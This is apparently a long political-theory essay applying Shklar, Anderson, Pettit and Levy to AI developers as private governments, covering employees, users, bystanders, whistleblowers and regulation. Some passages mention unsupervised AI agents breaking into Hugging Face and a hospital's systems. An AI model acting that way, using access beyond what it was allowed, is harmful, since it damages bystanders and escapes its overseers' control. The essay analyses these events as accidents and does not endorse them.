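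On the wide reading, liberals feared the state because of the inequality between people who can hurt others and people who can't defend themselves, so they should worry about that inequality wherever it occurs. Hall takes this view and says explicitly that it extends to corporations. He answers Sangiovanni by pointing out that Shklar was saying what politics must deal with first, not limiting what it may deal with. A hospital that treats heart attacks before sprained ankles still treats ankles, and its rule for deciding who goes first is clear. This is a good answer, but it means that anyone who uses Shklar against AI companies has to accept that most of what those companies do is a less urgent concern.

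The political theorist Jacob Levy extended Shklar's ideas to ethnic and cultural politics in *The Multiculturalism of Fear* (2000), well before anyone applied them to AI. He argued that liberals should concentrate on preventing the violence, cruelty and humiliation that often come with ethnic politics, rather than on preserving or overcoming cultures. States commit much of this abuse, but ethnic groups also attack each other, and communities can be cruel to their own members. Levy's theory therefore covers a woman whose relatives beat her for marrying an outsider, even though no official harmed her. Hall counts Levy among the writers who stayed relatively faithful to Shklar.

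Levy changed who can commit the cruelty but largely kept the idea of cruelty as deliberate and often physical. According to Invernizzi, Hall's *Power and Powerlessness* (2025) similarly argues that hate speech can amount to public cruelty even when no state agent is involved, because it frightens vulnerable people, causes them emotional pain and limits their freedom. Here too, the harm is usually intended. Extending the idea to a careless AI company goes much further, because it changes both who does the harm and what sort of harm it is. The other subjects of Hall's book are torture, policing and immigration control, so even a leading defender of the wide reading focuses mostly on the state.

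Shklar's liberalism can be extended to private power without stretching the word cruelty. *Republican Elements in the Liberalism of Fear* (Ashenden and Hess, 2020) starts from her late book *American Citizenship* (1991), which is about voting and earning. Republicans used to think that a citizen had to be independent, which mostly meant living off his own land. In an industrial economy most people depend on wages, and Shklar argued that someone who loses a job through no fault of his own loses standing among his fellow citizens as well as income. Ashenden and Hess conclude that she was aiming at freedom from domination, though she didn't use the term. If they are right, her liberalism gives grounds to object to the position of the researcher with the visa even if her manager has said nothing to her.

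But Shklar also distrusted the public remedies. Ashenden and Hess note that she hesitated to make earning a living a constitutional right and thought welfare systems often create new forms of dependence.

The wide reading fits what Shklar wrote better than the narrow one, provided it keeps her order of priorities. That order has to be a rule for cases where restraining the state conflicts with restraining private power. It can't mean that liberals should leave private power alone until states stop being cruel, because Hall is surely right that they never will. If a government proposed to let the police search everyone's conversations with chatbots to catch misuse, a liberal of fear should oppose the plan, because it would give armed officials a new way to intimidate people. If the government proposed to make developers admit outside safety testers, the conflict would be much smaller, and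 the same liberal could judge the proposal on its merits.

### Failing to stop a preventable harm

Shklar's idea of passive injustice fits the hospital patient's case better than cruelty does. In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), she described it as the failure of officials and citizens to stop wrongdoing or prevent suffering when they could. She criticised what she called the normal model of justice for leaving this out, since under that model injustice happens only when someone breaks a rule or an institution stops being impartial.

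In her own example, which Invernizzi retells, a cashier gives a shopper the wrong change and ignores her protests. A woman next to her in the queue sees what has happened and says nothing. On this account both the cashier and the silent woman are passively unjust. In the hospital case, the silent woman's counterpart might be an engineer who noticed that nobody was watching the agent and went home anyway, or an official who filed reports of earlier break-ins without reading them.

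None of these people has to intend any harm. Shklar made this point against Hayek, who held that market outcomes can't be unjust even when they bring undeserved bad luck. She replied that "the origin of injury" matters less than whether someone could have prevented the injury or made it less severe. This argument doesn't require intention, unlike her definitions of cruelty.

The company in the hospital case will probably call the break-in an accident. Shklar expected this sort of disagreement. Hall explains that she thought what people count as misfortune depends partly on technology and ideology, and that the powerful have an interest in calling hardship misfortune when it may be injustice. A developer might say that nobody could have foreseen how a new kind of agent would behave. That may be true the first time, but it is much harder to believe after several well-publicised break-ins. Shklar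 wanted people to listen to victims first and give them initial credit, while accepting that the evidence may go against them.

Passive injustice has limits as a complaint about developers. Shklar called it a civic failing, not a crime, and according to Invernizzi she applied it only to citizens of constitutional democracies, who can usually speak up without risking their lives. Failing to act isn't always unjust. A senator who has never looked into AI safety may be passively unjust, but one who studied a testing law and concluded that it would do more harm than good has reached a view that others may dispute. The idea also spreads the blame. The company that left its agent running was careless in the ordinary way, and passive injustice mostly adds blame for other people who should have acted.

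Scholars disagree about whether passive injustice belongs to the liberalism of fear. Hall thinks the two ideas complement each other, because people can't reduce intimidation without hearing from those who suffer it. Douglass (2023) argues in *Cruelty, Injustice, and the Liberalism of Fear* for keeping them apart. He points out that Shklar published essays on both subjects in 1989 but never mentioned the liberalism of fear, or putting cruelty first, in her work on injustice. He finds a more demanding and more republican idea of citizenship in that work. He worries that this idea could make cruelty easier, because people who think too much about the duties of democratic citizens may come to regard injustice as a worse evil than cruelty.

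Douglass seems to have the stronger argument about the texts, and Shklar shared some of his worry. She did not want officials to have enough power to correct every passive injustice, because that might require an overbearing state. A government could prevent a lot of harm by AI agents if it monitored every computer that runs one, and someone who thinks preventable harm is the worst evil might accept this. A liberal who puts cruelty first would notice that the police could use the same system to find dissidents. That liberal could still support a law requiring companies to supervise their agents and report break-ins, because it would give officials much less power to abuse.

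## When does a private company count as a government?

Anderson (2015), in *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, quotes a letter from John Adams to show that people once used the word "government" for much more than the state. His wife Abigail had asked for limits on husbands' power. Unpersuaded, he replied that he had already heard complaints that the revolution had loosened "the bonds of government" everywhere, so that apprentices disobeyed their masters and colleges had grown turbulent. He added that men knew better than to repeal their "masculine systems". Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, gave the work as two lectures at Princeton, and they became the core of her book *Private Government* (2017).

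Judith Shklar gave liberals reasons to worry about private intimidation, but she didn't say when a company's relationship to people resembles a government's. Anderson offers a test for this, which she designed for employers. It gives different results for the different groups of people an AI developer affects.

### Decisions that are none of your business

In Anderson's definition, government exists wherever some people have the authority to give others orders, backed by sanctions, in at least one part of life. The state is one government among many, including those run by ship's captains and parents.

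A government is private, in her sense, when the people who run it treat its decisions as none of their subjects' business. The subjects have no say in how it operates, and outside a few narrow cases they can't demand that anyone consider their interests. Often they have no right to know what it has decided or why.

For Anderson, the same thing can be private to one person and public to another, whereas "private" usually means "not run by the state". A golf club's affairs are private to passers-by but public to its members, who can read the accounts and vote out the treasurer. An absolute monarchy was a state, yet its affairs were private to its subjects, and people struggled for centuries to make them public. A company could therefore become less of a private government without the state taking it over, by giving the people under its authority a say.

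Anderson treats this as a matter of degree, because laws, customs and other pressures can check a private government. The useful questions are therefore whom a company can command, on what matters, and how far those people can challenge its orders.

### Free markets before the factory

Anderson thinks most people find the idea of private government strange because their picture of a free market dates from before large companies existed. In seventeenth-century England, guilds tried, fined and jailed members who broke their rules on prices. Church courts fined parishioners for conduct that was otherwise lawful. A master could withhold a servant's pay over a single missed day. The Levellers, a radical movement of the English Civil War, defended private property and free trade against this order because these let a man work for himself instead of under a master.

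Later defenders of the market had similar hopes. Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker all worked for themselves. Thomas Paine argued for low taxes and free trade with America in mind, where most free workers could expect to become self-employed. Abraham Lincoln still described wage labour as a stage in which a young man saved for tools or land.

The Industrial Revolution ended this prospect for most people. Few workers could afford a steam-powered mill, so large firms replaced small proprietors. The master of a small workshop had worked beside his men and couldn't set a pace he wouldn't keep himself, while a factory owner might not even work in the same building. Yet people still defended markets as a way to free workers from masters.

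Stephen Macedo's *Introduction* to the book reports that two of the scholars who replied to Anderson at Princeton doubted parts of this history. The historian Ann Hughes pointed out that many Levellers would have denied the vote to servants, beggars and women, and that markets were hurting people before the factories came. The literary scholar David Bromwich doubted that market freedom had ever been a sufficient basis for political freedom. Anderson accepted that markets had harmed some workers earlier, but said her subject was what people had believed about markets. Her main point survives these objections because it requires only that the old argument for market society assumed widespread self-employment, whether or not that society was good.

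That assumption is even less realistic for frontier AI. A cotton mill was expensive, but training a leading model takes far more money and equipment, so hardly anyone who dislikes a developer's rules can build a rival.

### How far an employer's authority reaches

Anderson asks her audience to imagine a society in which the government owns everything, appoints everyone's superiors and can exile people who disobey. She then says she has described an ordinary American company, where the chief executive is the dictator and dismissal is exile. She supports this provocative comparison mainly with law and examples.

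Employment in the United States is at will by default, which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason or none unless a statute forbids the reason. Anderson notes that only about half of American workers have even partial legal protection for what they say off duty. Most workers don't know this, because employers seldom use the power and give no warning when they do.

Her examples cover a century. In the early 1900s, Ford sent inspectors unannounced into workers' homes, and a man could earn the company's five dollars a day only if he kept the house clean, didn't drink and didn't take in lodgers. More recently, Penn State University threatened to charge employees $100 a month if they didn't complete a health survey that asked about their sex lives and plans for children. In the book's preface, Anderson adds that Apple searched the bags of its shop staff, who could spend half an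 hour a day waiting in line unpaid.

She concedes that employers are weaker than states because their punishments are milder and leaving them is usually easier. But they control people in more detail. Traffic law lets drivers choose where to go, while Walmart tells its drivers what to collect, when to deliver it and which road to take.

Economists have a good explanation for part of managers' power over workers. Nobody can write a contract that covers everything a worker might need to do, so firms run better if managers can redirect people as problems arise. Anderson accepts this explanation, but it applies only to the working day. A manager may need to move a worker from packing to loading at short notice but doesn't need to control how she votes.

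Some economists deny that employers have authority at all. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that a boss who tells an employee to type a letter is like a customer who asks a grocer for tuna. Either side can end the arrangement, so the boss, they said, has no more power over the employee than the customer has over the grocer. Anderson answers that a manager can also demote people, cut their pay or give them the worst shifts, and that an employee who quits doesn't remove the manager from his post. Her best reply is that a worker has to be present to supply her labour, whereas a grocer who hands over tuna remains as independent as before.

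### Is it so bad to have a boss?

The economist Tyler Cowen thought Anderson had exaggerated. In his *Tanner lecture comment* (2015), he argued that an employer's power matters little if workers can leave easily, and that she had offered little evidence of monopsony, which is an employer's power over wages when workers have few alternatives. The best study he knew found that even Walmart had little of this power outside parts of the rural South and centre. He also thought that employers with such power might offer a relaxed workplace so that they could pay less, rather than restrict workers' freedom.

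Cowen added that a dispute between a boss and a worker is often a dispute among workers. A firm that fires someone for racist posts on Facebook, for example, may be protecting his colleagues. He believed that the power to fire benefited workers and customers overall, that abuses of it were relatively few, and that Anderson had never counted them.

Later evidence counts against the first part of Cowen's argument. Naidu and Carr, in *If You Don't Like Your Job, Can You Always Quit?*, report that a 10% pay cut makes workers only 20–30% more likely to quit. If workers could move freely to equally good jobs, nearly all would leave. Their model implies that workers receive about 80–85% of the value they produce. This shows that employers have considerable power over pay, but not that they use it to police workers' private lives, so it doesn't refute Cowen's second point. Cetty, in *Understanding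 the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, objects that trading freedom for wages requires bargaining power, which many workers lack, especially when jobs are scarce. Cetty presents the paper, which has a preface by Anderson, as a basis for further research rather than a final verdict.

In Macedo's summary, Anderson replied to Cowen that abuse is common at the bottom of the hierarchy, where employers steal wages and change schedules without notice. She said workers get respect roughly in proportion to their market value, so they need a voice as well as the right to leave. Cowen had doubts about voice too, and cited a study which found that Germany's system of worker representatives on company boards cost shareholders about 26% of their firms' value.

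The philosopher Niko Kolodny agreed with Anderson that something is wrong with being ruled at work, but asked what it is. He doubted that the problem is rule by a person rather than by laws, because people write and apply laws too. The blog post *Private Authoritarianism* (2019) quotes his comparison between an idealised state, whose laws are democratic, and McDonald's, whose laws are "oligarchic". Employees can't hold their rulers to account as equals the way citizens can.

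Kolodny then gave three reasons why subordination at work might still matter less than political subordination. People can leave a job more easily than a country, they consent more fully to taking it, and a democratic state can regulate the employer. Anderson granted that firms need hierarchy and that full workplace democracy may be impractical, but she considered some control over one's working life a basic human need.

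Kolodny's third reason is the most important for AI companies. If an elected legislature can overrule a chief executive whenever it likes, nobody is ultimately at his mercy. But the legislature has to know enough to act, and outsiders learn about a developer's newest models mostly from the developer.

### The kind master

Anderson would object to an employer's unchecked authority even if every boss were pleasant. Her objection rests on the idea of domination, developed chiefly by Philip Pettit. By Pettit's definition, which Hamilton (2025) quotes in *Digital Domination*, one person dominates another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

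In the republicans' standard example, a kind master meets all three conditions even if he never interferes. His slave will probably watch his moods, flatter him and avoid anything he might dislike, so the master still controls much of what the slave does. Pettit (2026) writes in *Domination and Subordination* that even a small degree of domination reduces a person's freedom somewhat.

Interference can also occur without domination. A friend who locks a recovering alcoholic's drinks cupboard limits his choices but does not dominate him, because the friend acts on his behalf and he can ask for the key back. For Pettit, interference in the objectionable sense is also more or less intentional. A train passenger who happens to take someone else's favourite seat spoils that person's plan but does not interfere in this sense.

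Kolodny disagrees with Pettit about what is wrong with the kind master. In *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, he suggests that many familiar political ideals, including democracy, rest on "claims against inferiority". On this view, the slave's deepest complaint is that he ranks below another person, and the threat to his choices is secondary. The two accounts may lead to different reforms for an AI company. If a developer published all its rules and let an independent tribunal overturn them, it would lose much of its power to act with impunity, which is what worries Pettit. Someone persuaded by Kolodny could still object that a few executives write the rules and everyone else can only appeal.

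Matthew Hamilton's paper applies Pettit's idea to AI, though most of his cases concern advertising and social media rather than frontier developers. In one, a man shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements might give away the surprise. No one has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit an algorithm he can't control. Hamilton compares him to the slave who flatters his master. He also argues that companies can influence opinions and elections by choosing what people see, and that national governments struggle to hold these companies to account because the companies operate across borders and change quickly.

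The paper is weakest on what it takes to prove that a company has the capacity to influence people. Hamilton admits that recent research has dispelled some of the fears about social media, but says that the potential to influence people is enough to compromise their freedom. Under Pettit's definition, a critic doesn't have to show that a company has used its power, but does have to show that the company has it. If feeds can't change many people's political views, their owners don't dominate anyone in that respect, however little they answer to the public.

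Hamilton also stretches the idea of domination rather far. He suggests that academics who write with a journal's ranking in mind are in something like the slave's position, and he accepts that newspapers and television might dominate their audiences too. If "domination" covers so much, it has the same problem that Shklar's critics saw in a broad use of "fear".

Hamilton's one case about a frontier developer looks much more like interference at will than an advertisement for rings does. Victor Miller used ChatGPT to create a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI ended the experiment by cutting off his access. Miller could still have run without the chatbot, so OpenAI didn't exclude anyone from politics, and Hamilton grants that the decision may have been reasonable. But OpenAI settled a question about an election by enforcing its own rules, and voters had no say.

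Hamilton's remedies follow from what Pettit calls antipower, the ability of weaker people to exert control in return. Hamilton wants companies to explain their recommendations and let users override them, and he wants international institutions where people can contest what an algorithm has done. These remedies would address domination even by a company that behaves well, although the international institutions would be far harder to build than an override feature.

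### Whom does an AI developer govern?

Anderson's definition applies most plainly to a developer's own employees. Managers give them orders and can dismiss them, and employment at will is the default in most American states. The best-paid researchers seem to be an exception. They resemble the star academics, athletes and entertainers whom Anderson excludes because they can negotiate their own terms. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also does not enforce most noncompete agreements. OpenAI's employees have shown leverage that few of the workers Anderson writes about have. In November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Sam Altman resigned, and he was back within days.

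The company regains some of that power through money and secrecy. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some people were most of their wealth. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. That July, Anthropic said it had put similar promises into some severance agreements but would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

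OpenAI's clause is a striking case of private government because it applied to people who had left. Quitting normally ends a boss's authority, which is why Cowen emphasises it so much. A former researcher who stays silent to keep her shares is still following the company's orders. Altman's defence, that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, resembles the kind master's. If the company had the power to take them, knowing it had never done so would have been little comfort to someone deciding whether to talk to a journalist.

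The law has since improved a little. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish employees responsible for assessing or managing catastrophic risks if they report such a danger to the authorities or their superiors. It also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't cover going to the press, and an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger has weaker protection. A researcher whose visa is tied to her job has another reason to stay silent, and Cowen wants governments to stop tying immigration status to particular jobs.

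A developer's ordinary users are much closer to the grocer's customers. OpenAI sets conditions for using its product, and its heaviest penalty is to close a user's account. It doesn't tell a student when to get up or what to study. Anderson's definition can still apply, because users face rules and a sanction and have no vote on either. But the rules cover only a small part of most users' lives. That part grows as they come to depend on the service, and losing an account is a much heavier sanction for a blind man who uses an AI system to read his post and check his medicine.

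Businesses that build products on a developer's model fall somewhere between employees and users. Suppose a small firm sells a tutoring program to schools, and the developer changes its rules about what the model may discuss with teenagers. The firm can't override those rules, so it has to redesign its lessons or lose the model, and without the model it has nothing to sell. It owns its brand and hires its own staff, but it has to obey the developer on what its lessons may cover.

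Anderson describes a similar, older arrangement. Between the Civil War and the First World War, some New England factories rented floor space and machinery to independent contractors, each of whom made one part of the product. The contractors were legally independent, but they depended so heavily on one another that they bargained opportunistically and hoarded information, and hierarchical firms eventually replaced them. The tutoring firm is also legally independent and works with another company's machine. Whether it is subject to a private government depends largely on its size and its alternatives. A bank that spends millions a year on a model can negotiate over the rules and keep a second supplier ready, so its relationship with the developer is closer to an ordinary contract.

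Bystanders are in a different position. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was not governing Hugging Face by Anderson's definition, because it had given the company no orders and had no penalty to threaten it with. Nor does a developer govern a clerk who loses her job because her employer buys its AI system. She may be under her employer's private government, but the developer has never given her an instruction.

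Pettit's definition doesn't fit an unintended break-in much better. It comes closer to describing the position of Firefox's users while OpenAI knew of unrepaired flaws in the browser. But exploiting those flaws would have been a crime, so OpenAI could have done it with impunity only if nobody was likely to find out.

The bystander's complaint is still serious. If a runaway agent delays a patient's operation, the patient may suffer more than any employee or user. But his complaint is about exposure to risk, and the remedies that suit employees won't help him much. A works council at OpenAI would give researchers a voice, but they might use it to ask for higher pay rather than safer agents. Protecting whistleblowers would help him more, because an employee may be the only person who both knows about the danger and is willing to report it.

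### What the law gives a corporation

Bystanders may have a better claim against the company's legal form. The political theorist David Ciepley and the philosopher Tully Rector have argued that corporations owe the public a justification because public law creates them. In *Beyond Public and Private* (2013), Ciepley called them "franchise governments", because the state grants them their legal personality and their authority over the people inside them. A corporation can own property in its own name and outlive its founders. Its shareholders usually can't lose more than they invested, even if it causes damage that it can't pay for.

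On the opposing view, a corporation is only a network of contracts that investors, managers, workers and suppliers have agreed to. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling put forward a version of this view in 1976. If they are right, the state merely saves people the trouble of writing the same agreement repeatedly, and a developer needs no more public justification than a married couple or a chess club does.

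Anderson's account of employment gives some reason to doubt this. She points out that the corporation, not its shareholders, legally owns the firm's assets, and that most workers never negotiate the limits of their employer's authority, which the law sets instead. She compares this with marriage under the old common law, which took away a wife's right to own property or make contracts. The bride had consented to the marriage, but the law allowed no other terms.

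The public-law argument can imply too much, though. The state also defines and enforces contracts, copyrights and the ownership of bicycles, and nobody thinks a cyclist must justify to the public where he rides. A legislature should be able to defend the rules it makes for corporations, but that doesn't mean a corporation must publicly defend everything it does within them, such as hiring one designer rather than another.

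Limited liability is a stronger case, because contracts alone can't explain all of it. A bank that lends money to a developer can agree not to pursue the shareholders and charge more interest. A hospital whose systems are crashed by the developer's agent has made no such agreement and got nothing in exchange. If the damage comes to more than the company and its insurers can pay, the law leaves the hospital with the rest of the loss. Legislatures had good reasons for this rule, since few people would invest in a large company if they could lose their homes over its mistakes. But it is a public privilege that shifts risk onto strangers, so the public can reasonably attach conditions to it, such as compulsory insurance or outside inspection of the most dangerous systems.

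## Do AI companies protect people from the state or rule them in its place?

If AI companies had to carry insurance or accept outside inspection, the government would usually be the enforcer. Liberals have long disagreed about whether this kind of control makes people freer. Some think people are safest when the state restrains powerful organisations, while others want organisations strong enough to resist the state. Jacob Levy traces the disagreement in *Rationalism, Pluralism, and Freedom* (2015), but he leaves out business, so what he says about churches and universities may not hold for AI developers.

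### Two theories of where the danger lies

Levy writes about intermediate groups, which are organisations that stand between the individual and the central state. Reason's *Two Liberalisms*, a review of the book, lists his examples: churches, ethnic groups, voluntary associations, universities and families, as well as towns and provinces. Pluralist liberals think the central state is the greater threat to freedom and groups should check it. Rationalist liberals think local and group power is the greater threat and the state should check it. (Levy's "rationalist" refers to bureaucracies that impose uniform rules, and doesn't imply that the other side is unreasonable.)

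Pluralists fear the "man of system", Adam Smith's name for a reformer who thinks he can arrange people like pieces on a chessboard, while rationalists fear the nosy neighbor who keeps track of other people's dinner guests.

In *Rationalism, Pluralism, and the History of Liberal Ideas*, his contribution to a 2016 online debate, Levy argues that the two sides disagree about who is more likely to oppress people, but needn't disagree about basic morality, such as whether groups have rights. For example, French law forbids headscarves in state schools, which its defenders say frees Muslim girls from pressure at home. Defenders of American law, which protects the headscarf, say it frees them from pressure by officials. To choose between these laws, a liberal needs to know which pressure girls face.

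Levy traces rationalist liberalism back to social contract theory, in which people without a government agree to create one. The theory places no group between the individual and the sovereign, so a church or a city has no authority of its own. Thomas Hobbes compared such groups to "worms in the entrails of a natural man". Locke was less hostile to them, but he treated a church as no more than the people in it.

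Pluralist liberalism owes more to the idea of an "ancient", or long-standing, constitution. Its defenders pointed out that European towns, guilds and provinces had run their own affairs before kings centralised power. In the sixteenth century, French Calvinists such as François Hotman argued that nobles and city magistrates had a duty to lead resistance to a tyrant. This was more practical than giving the right to "the people", who had no institution through which to make decisions. But some defenders of the ancient constitution cared little for individuals. Johannes Althusius wrote in 1603 that cities and provinces were members of the realm, like the walls and roof of a house, while individuals were only the boards and nails. Levy doesn't count these writers as liberals, since they sometimes defended the power of feudal lords.

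He thinks Montesquieu turned their idea into a liberal one. Montesquieu believed that a king would become a despot unless nobles, clergy, towns and the aristocratic courts called *parlements* could refuse him. Levy explains in *Pluralism Without Privilege?* that these groups needed a motive to refuse as well as the power. Noble officers sometimes disobeyed royal orders they thought dishonourable, and the king couldn't easily control their sense of honour because it came from family and personal merit. Montesquieu called the nobles' privileges "odious in themselves" but thought them useful.

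These courts could stand up to the king, but they could also put innocent people to death, which is one reason Voltaire preferred a strong king. Koyama (2015), in *Jacob T. Levy*, recalls the case of Jean Calas, a Protestant whom a *parlement* executed for murdering his son, though the son had very probably killed himself.

### Why Levy thinks nobody can merge them

John Stuart Mill and Alexis de Tocqueville both feared that democracy might crush individuality, but Mill worried more about local power and Tocqueville about central power. Mill wrote in 1862 that "any despotism is preferable to local despotism", because he thought a distant government would at least listen to educated people. Tocqueville thought that self-governing towns and provinces kept alive a habit of resistance, and that a state could oppress people more easily once they all obeyed the same laws.

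In Levy's view, Mill and Tocqueville were each right about some things for the same reason that they were wrong about others. Mill's suspicion of local power helped him see that husbands could be tyrants, but his trust in distant government led him to defend British rule in India. Tocqueville understood what associations do for freedom, yet he thought men's authority over women in the family was natural. The worst mistake was made by the historian Lord Acton, who was so worried about central power that he supported the Confederacy in the American Civil War, although he knew slavery was evil.

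Levy concludes that liberals can't combine the two theories into one that keeps the virtues of both. Hertzberg (2016) explains why in *Rationalism, pluralism, and freedom*. A state strong enough to free people from an oppressive group can oppress them itself, and a group strong enough to resist the state can oppress its own members.

Koyama describes two simple solutions that Levy rejects. One is to leave groups alone as long as their members are free to quit, but someone whose community denied her an education may have nowhere to go. The other is to make every group follow the rules that bind a liberal state, but then a church could not turn anyone away and Alcoholics Anonymous could not ask its members to stop drinking.

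Hertzberg finds Levy's conclusion somewhat unsatisfying because it offers little advice about how to balance the two dangers. In the 2016 debate, the historian David Hart proposed a practical alternative: side with the state or the group, whichever is doing more for individual liberty at the time. Levy also accepts case-by-case judgement and generally favours pluralism, but he warns that liberals who judge this way will bring their blind spots with them, as Acton did.

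### What Levy says about business

In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Rationalism Pluralism and Freedom*, Levy acknowledged that his book leaves out "the world of commerce" and that readers often complained about this. He thought the problems there closely paralleled the ones he had discussed, since political theorists also tend to write about persons and states and neglect firms and unions. Even if he is right, it is still unclear whether a company deserves the respect that a pluralist gives a church.

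The legal scholar Gary Chartier asked in the 2016 debate why pluralists hadn't treated commercial associations as a counterweight to the state. Levy didn't answer him there, but he said that people need neutral ground between groups, where dissenters can go. He gave the market as one such place because its rules are impersonal. For example, a young man who leaves a strict religious community needs a landlord who will rent him a room without asking what he believes.

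An AI service could be part of this neutral ground, because the young man can ask it questions he couldn't ask at home. But if one developer's rules governed most such conversations, the ground would be less neutral than it looked.

Levy's *Pluralism Without Privilege?* comes closest to an answer. He doubts that firms competing for customers can restrain a centralising state, because people join and leave such firms too easily to fight for them. On his reading, Adam Smith disliked the privileges of nobles and provinces but thought they could help to check the government, whereas he thought the monopolies of the great merchant companies usually made central power stronger.

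### Is an AI developer an intermediate group?

An AI developer is an intermediate group in the sense that it stands between individuals and the state. But Schwartzberg argues in *We Have Always Been Talking About Headscarves* that defining these groups by their position lumps together bodies that work very differently, such as a family and a federal province. It's more useful to ask whether a developer has the qualities that made pluralists value intermediate groups.

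One difference is membership. Pagano (2026), in *The corporation from the Middle Ages to intellectual monopoly capitalism*, describes medieval corporations, such as guilds, towns and universities, as associations of persons, and the modern company as an association of assets in which even the shareholders aren't members. Someone who pays for ChatGPT is a customer of OpenAI and doesn't belong to it the way a weaver belonged to his guild or a burgher to his city.

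A developer's employees are more like members. When most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, they acted together much as a guild might, though many also had shares at stake. But the staff are a tiny fraction of the people who use OpenAI's models.

Pluralists defend a group's rules partly as an exercise of its members' freedom. Benjamin Constant, a French liberal, disliked monasteries. He wanted the state to let any monk leave who wished to, but not to drive out the rest, who had chosen that life together. OpenAI's users haven't chosen a life together, and they aren't exercising their freedom of association when the company changes its rules.

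Independence is harder to judge. Montesquieu himself called the intermediate powers "subordinate, and dependent", so a group doesn't have to be sovereign to qualify, but it does need some support that the government can't easily take away. A chartered city might have walls and its own courts, while an AI developer has paying customers in many countries and researchers the government would struggle to replace. But the developer also needs chips, electricity and data centres, which a government can restrict, and the government may be one of its larger customers.

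AI developers come closer than most companies to having a purpose of their own. Pagano writes that older corporations had missions such as spreading a faith or advancing education, whereas an ordinary company exists to make money and its shareholders can sell it. He cites an argument that people will make sacrifices for a territory or a faith but seldom for a business strategy. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Some of their researchers clearly believe in that purpose, and a few have resigned over it.

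The hardest test is whether a developer would resist the state when it mattered. Tocqueville admired the judges of the Parlement of Paris, which the king dissolved in 1771. They lost their positions, but according to Tocqueville none of them gave in. Other judges and lawyers then refused to cooperate with the crown. A chief executive who gave up as much would have to explain it to investors, and a rival might take the government's business immediately. Unlike the judges, developers have a technology the government badly wants. But refusal can still be expensive. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the defence secretary declared the company a supply chain risk.

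It is therefore doubtful that developers count as intermediate groups. They can sometimes act like one towards the government, which a pluralist has reason to value. But they are closer to Smith's merchant companies in their relationship with users, so a pluralist has much less reason to leave their rules alone.

### Would curbing companies strengthen the state?

Even a liberal who distrusts developers may think that regulating them is more dangerous than leaving them alone. Suppose parliament creates an agency to test every powerful model before release, which will need access to unreleased systems and the authority to keep them off the market. A few years later, a minister might quietly ask the agency to delay a model until its developer stops it from repeating corruption allegations against him. The developer could at worst have closed the accounts of the minister's critics, but the minister's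 government has police and prisons, and now it has power over AI too.

Chartier thinks that force is different in kind from other interference with freedom, and that concentrating power in officials' hands invites mischief. Hart adds that a powerful central state attracts the most dangerous people because it offers them a bigger stage than any local association can. Levy is less hostile to the state than either, but he still thinks its power tends to grow dangerously unless groups check it. He believes governments often claim to be protecting people from local oppression when they are not.

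This is a serious objection, and governments' record supports it. It should make liberals especially wary of giving officials wide discretion over what models may say. But it relies on two assumptions that are not generally true: that a company left alone will act as a check on the state, and that any limit on the company must give its power to officials.

Companies and governments may work together instead. Levy warned of "the worst of both worlds", in which the leaders of a group capture state power and use it against their own members and other groups. He gave the example of men's power over women, which states have often enforced. In the case of AI, a government might buy only from one developer and hinder the others, while that developer let the police search its users' conversations. Constant thought a state could roll over isolated individuals as if they were sand. This would be even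 easier if one company already held a record of what they were all thinking.

Hostility between the state and AI companies can also make both worse. Hertzberg describes a vicious circle in which the state suspects that a group is oppressing its members and clamps down, and the group responds by imposing stricter rules and refusing to compromise. He was writing about religious and cultural groups, but something similar could happen after an AI accident. If officials threatened to close a developer, it might stop telling them about smaller accidents, which would give them good reason to suspect it of hiding something.

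Chartier would avoid both problems by doing without the state. Levy asked what would then stop the leaders of powerful groups from forming a cartel, and why they wouldn't create a state if they needed one. Chartier replied that people would resist rulers they considered illegitimate, and that the state is itself the best tool for creating monopolies. He has a point about monopolies, but people can't resist what they don't know about, such as a developer's use of an unreleased model.

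### Limits that don't put officials in charge

Some remedies spread power out. A law can protect employees who report dangers, as California's already does for some. It can make developers publicly disclose their safety tests and accidents, so that journalists and rival engineers learn about them at the same time as ministers. It can also let victims sue. A judge in a damages case can act only after someone brings it, must give reasons for the decision, and has no general power to decide which models the public may use.

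These laws still carry some of the danger that pluralists fear, because the state has to pass them and run the courts. But they give officials far fewer opportunities to bully anyone than a licensing office would.

Sometimes the state can curb private power by doing less. Hart notes that many French guilds had come to depend on monopolies granted by the state. If a developer's position depended on a special exemption from lawsuits, parliament could weaken the developer by repealing the exemption, without creating a new agency.

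The history of slavery shows the limits of always choosing the weaker state. Hart reports that the economist Jean-Baptiste Say and his followers expected competition to wear slavery down once France stopped guaranteeing the colonies a market for their sugar and paying for troops to suppress revolts. But it took a revolutionary government to abolish slavery in 1848, so a liberal who followed that rule would have had to leave the slaves in bondage.

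Dispersing power probably won't be enough to protect people from every danger AI creates. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers may need secret information, and publishing their results could help the people they are trying to stop. A government may have to do the testing or closely supervise it. Liberals can limit the testers' authority to a short list of dangers and let developers appeal to a court, but this protection still requires giving the state some additional power.

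### When a developer refuses

Suppose an interior ministry orders a developer to search its users' conversations and report anyone organising a protest, and the developer refuses. If the ministry has no legal authority for the order, both rationalist and pluralist liberals should support the company. Levy thinks any liberal view must include protection against lawless executive power, and rationalists care about the rule of law at least as much as pluralists do.

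They start to disagree if parliament has passed a law authorising the search. A pluralist would still want the company to resist, and the courts to hear its case before it hands over any names. She would want a rule against cancelling its other government contracts as punishment. She would also want several independent developers, so that the ministry couldn't reach everyone by threatening one firm. She wouldn't be much troubled that the company's directors are unelected, since the judges of the Parlement of Paris were too.

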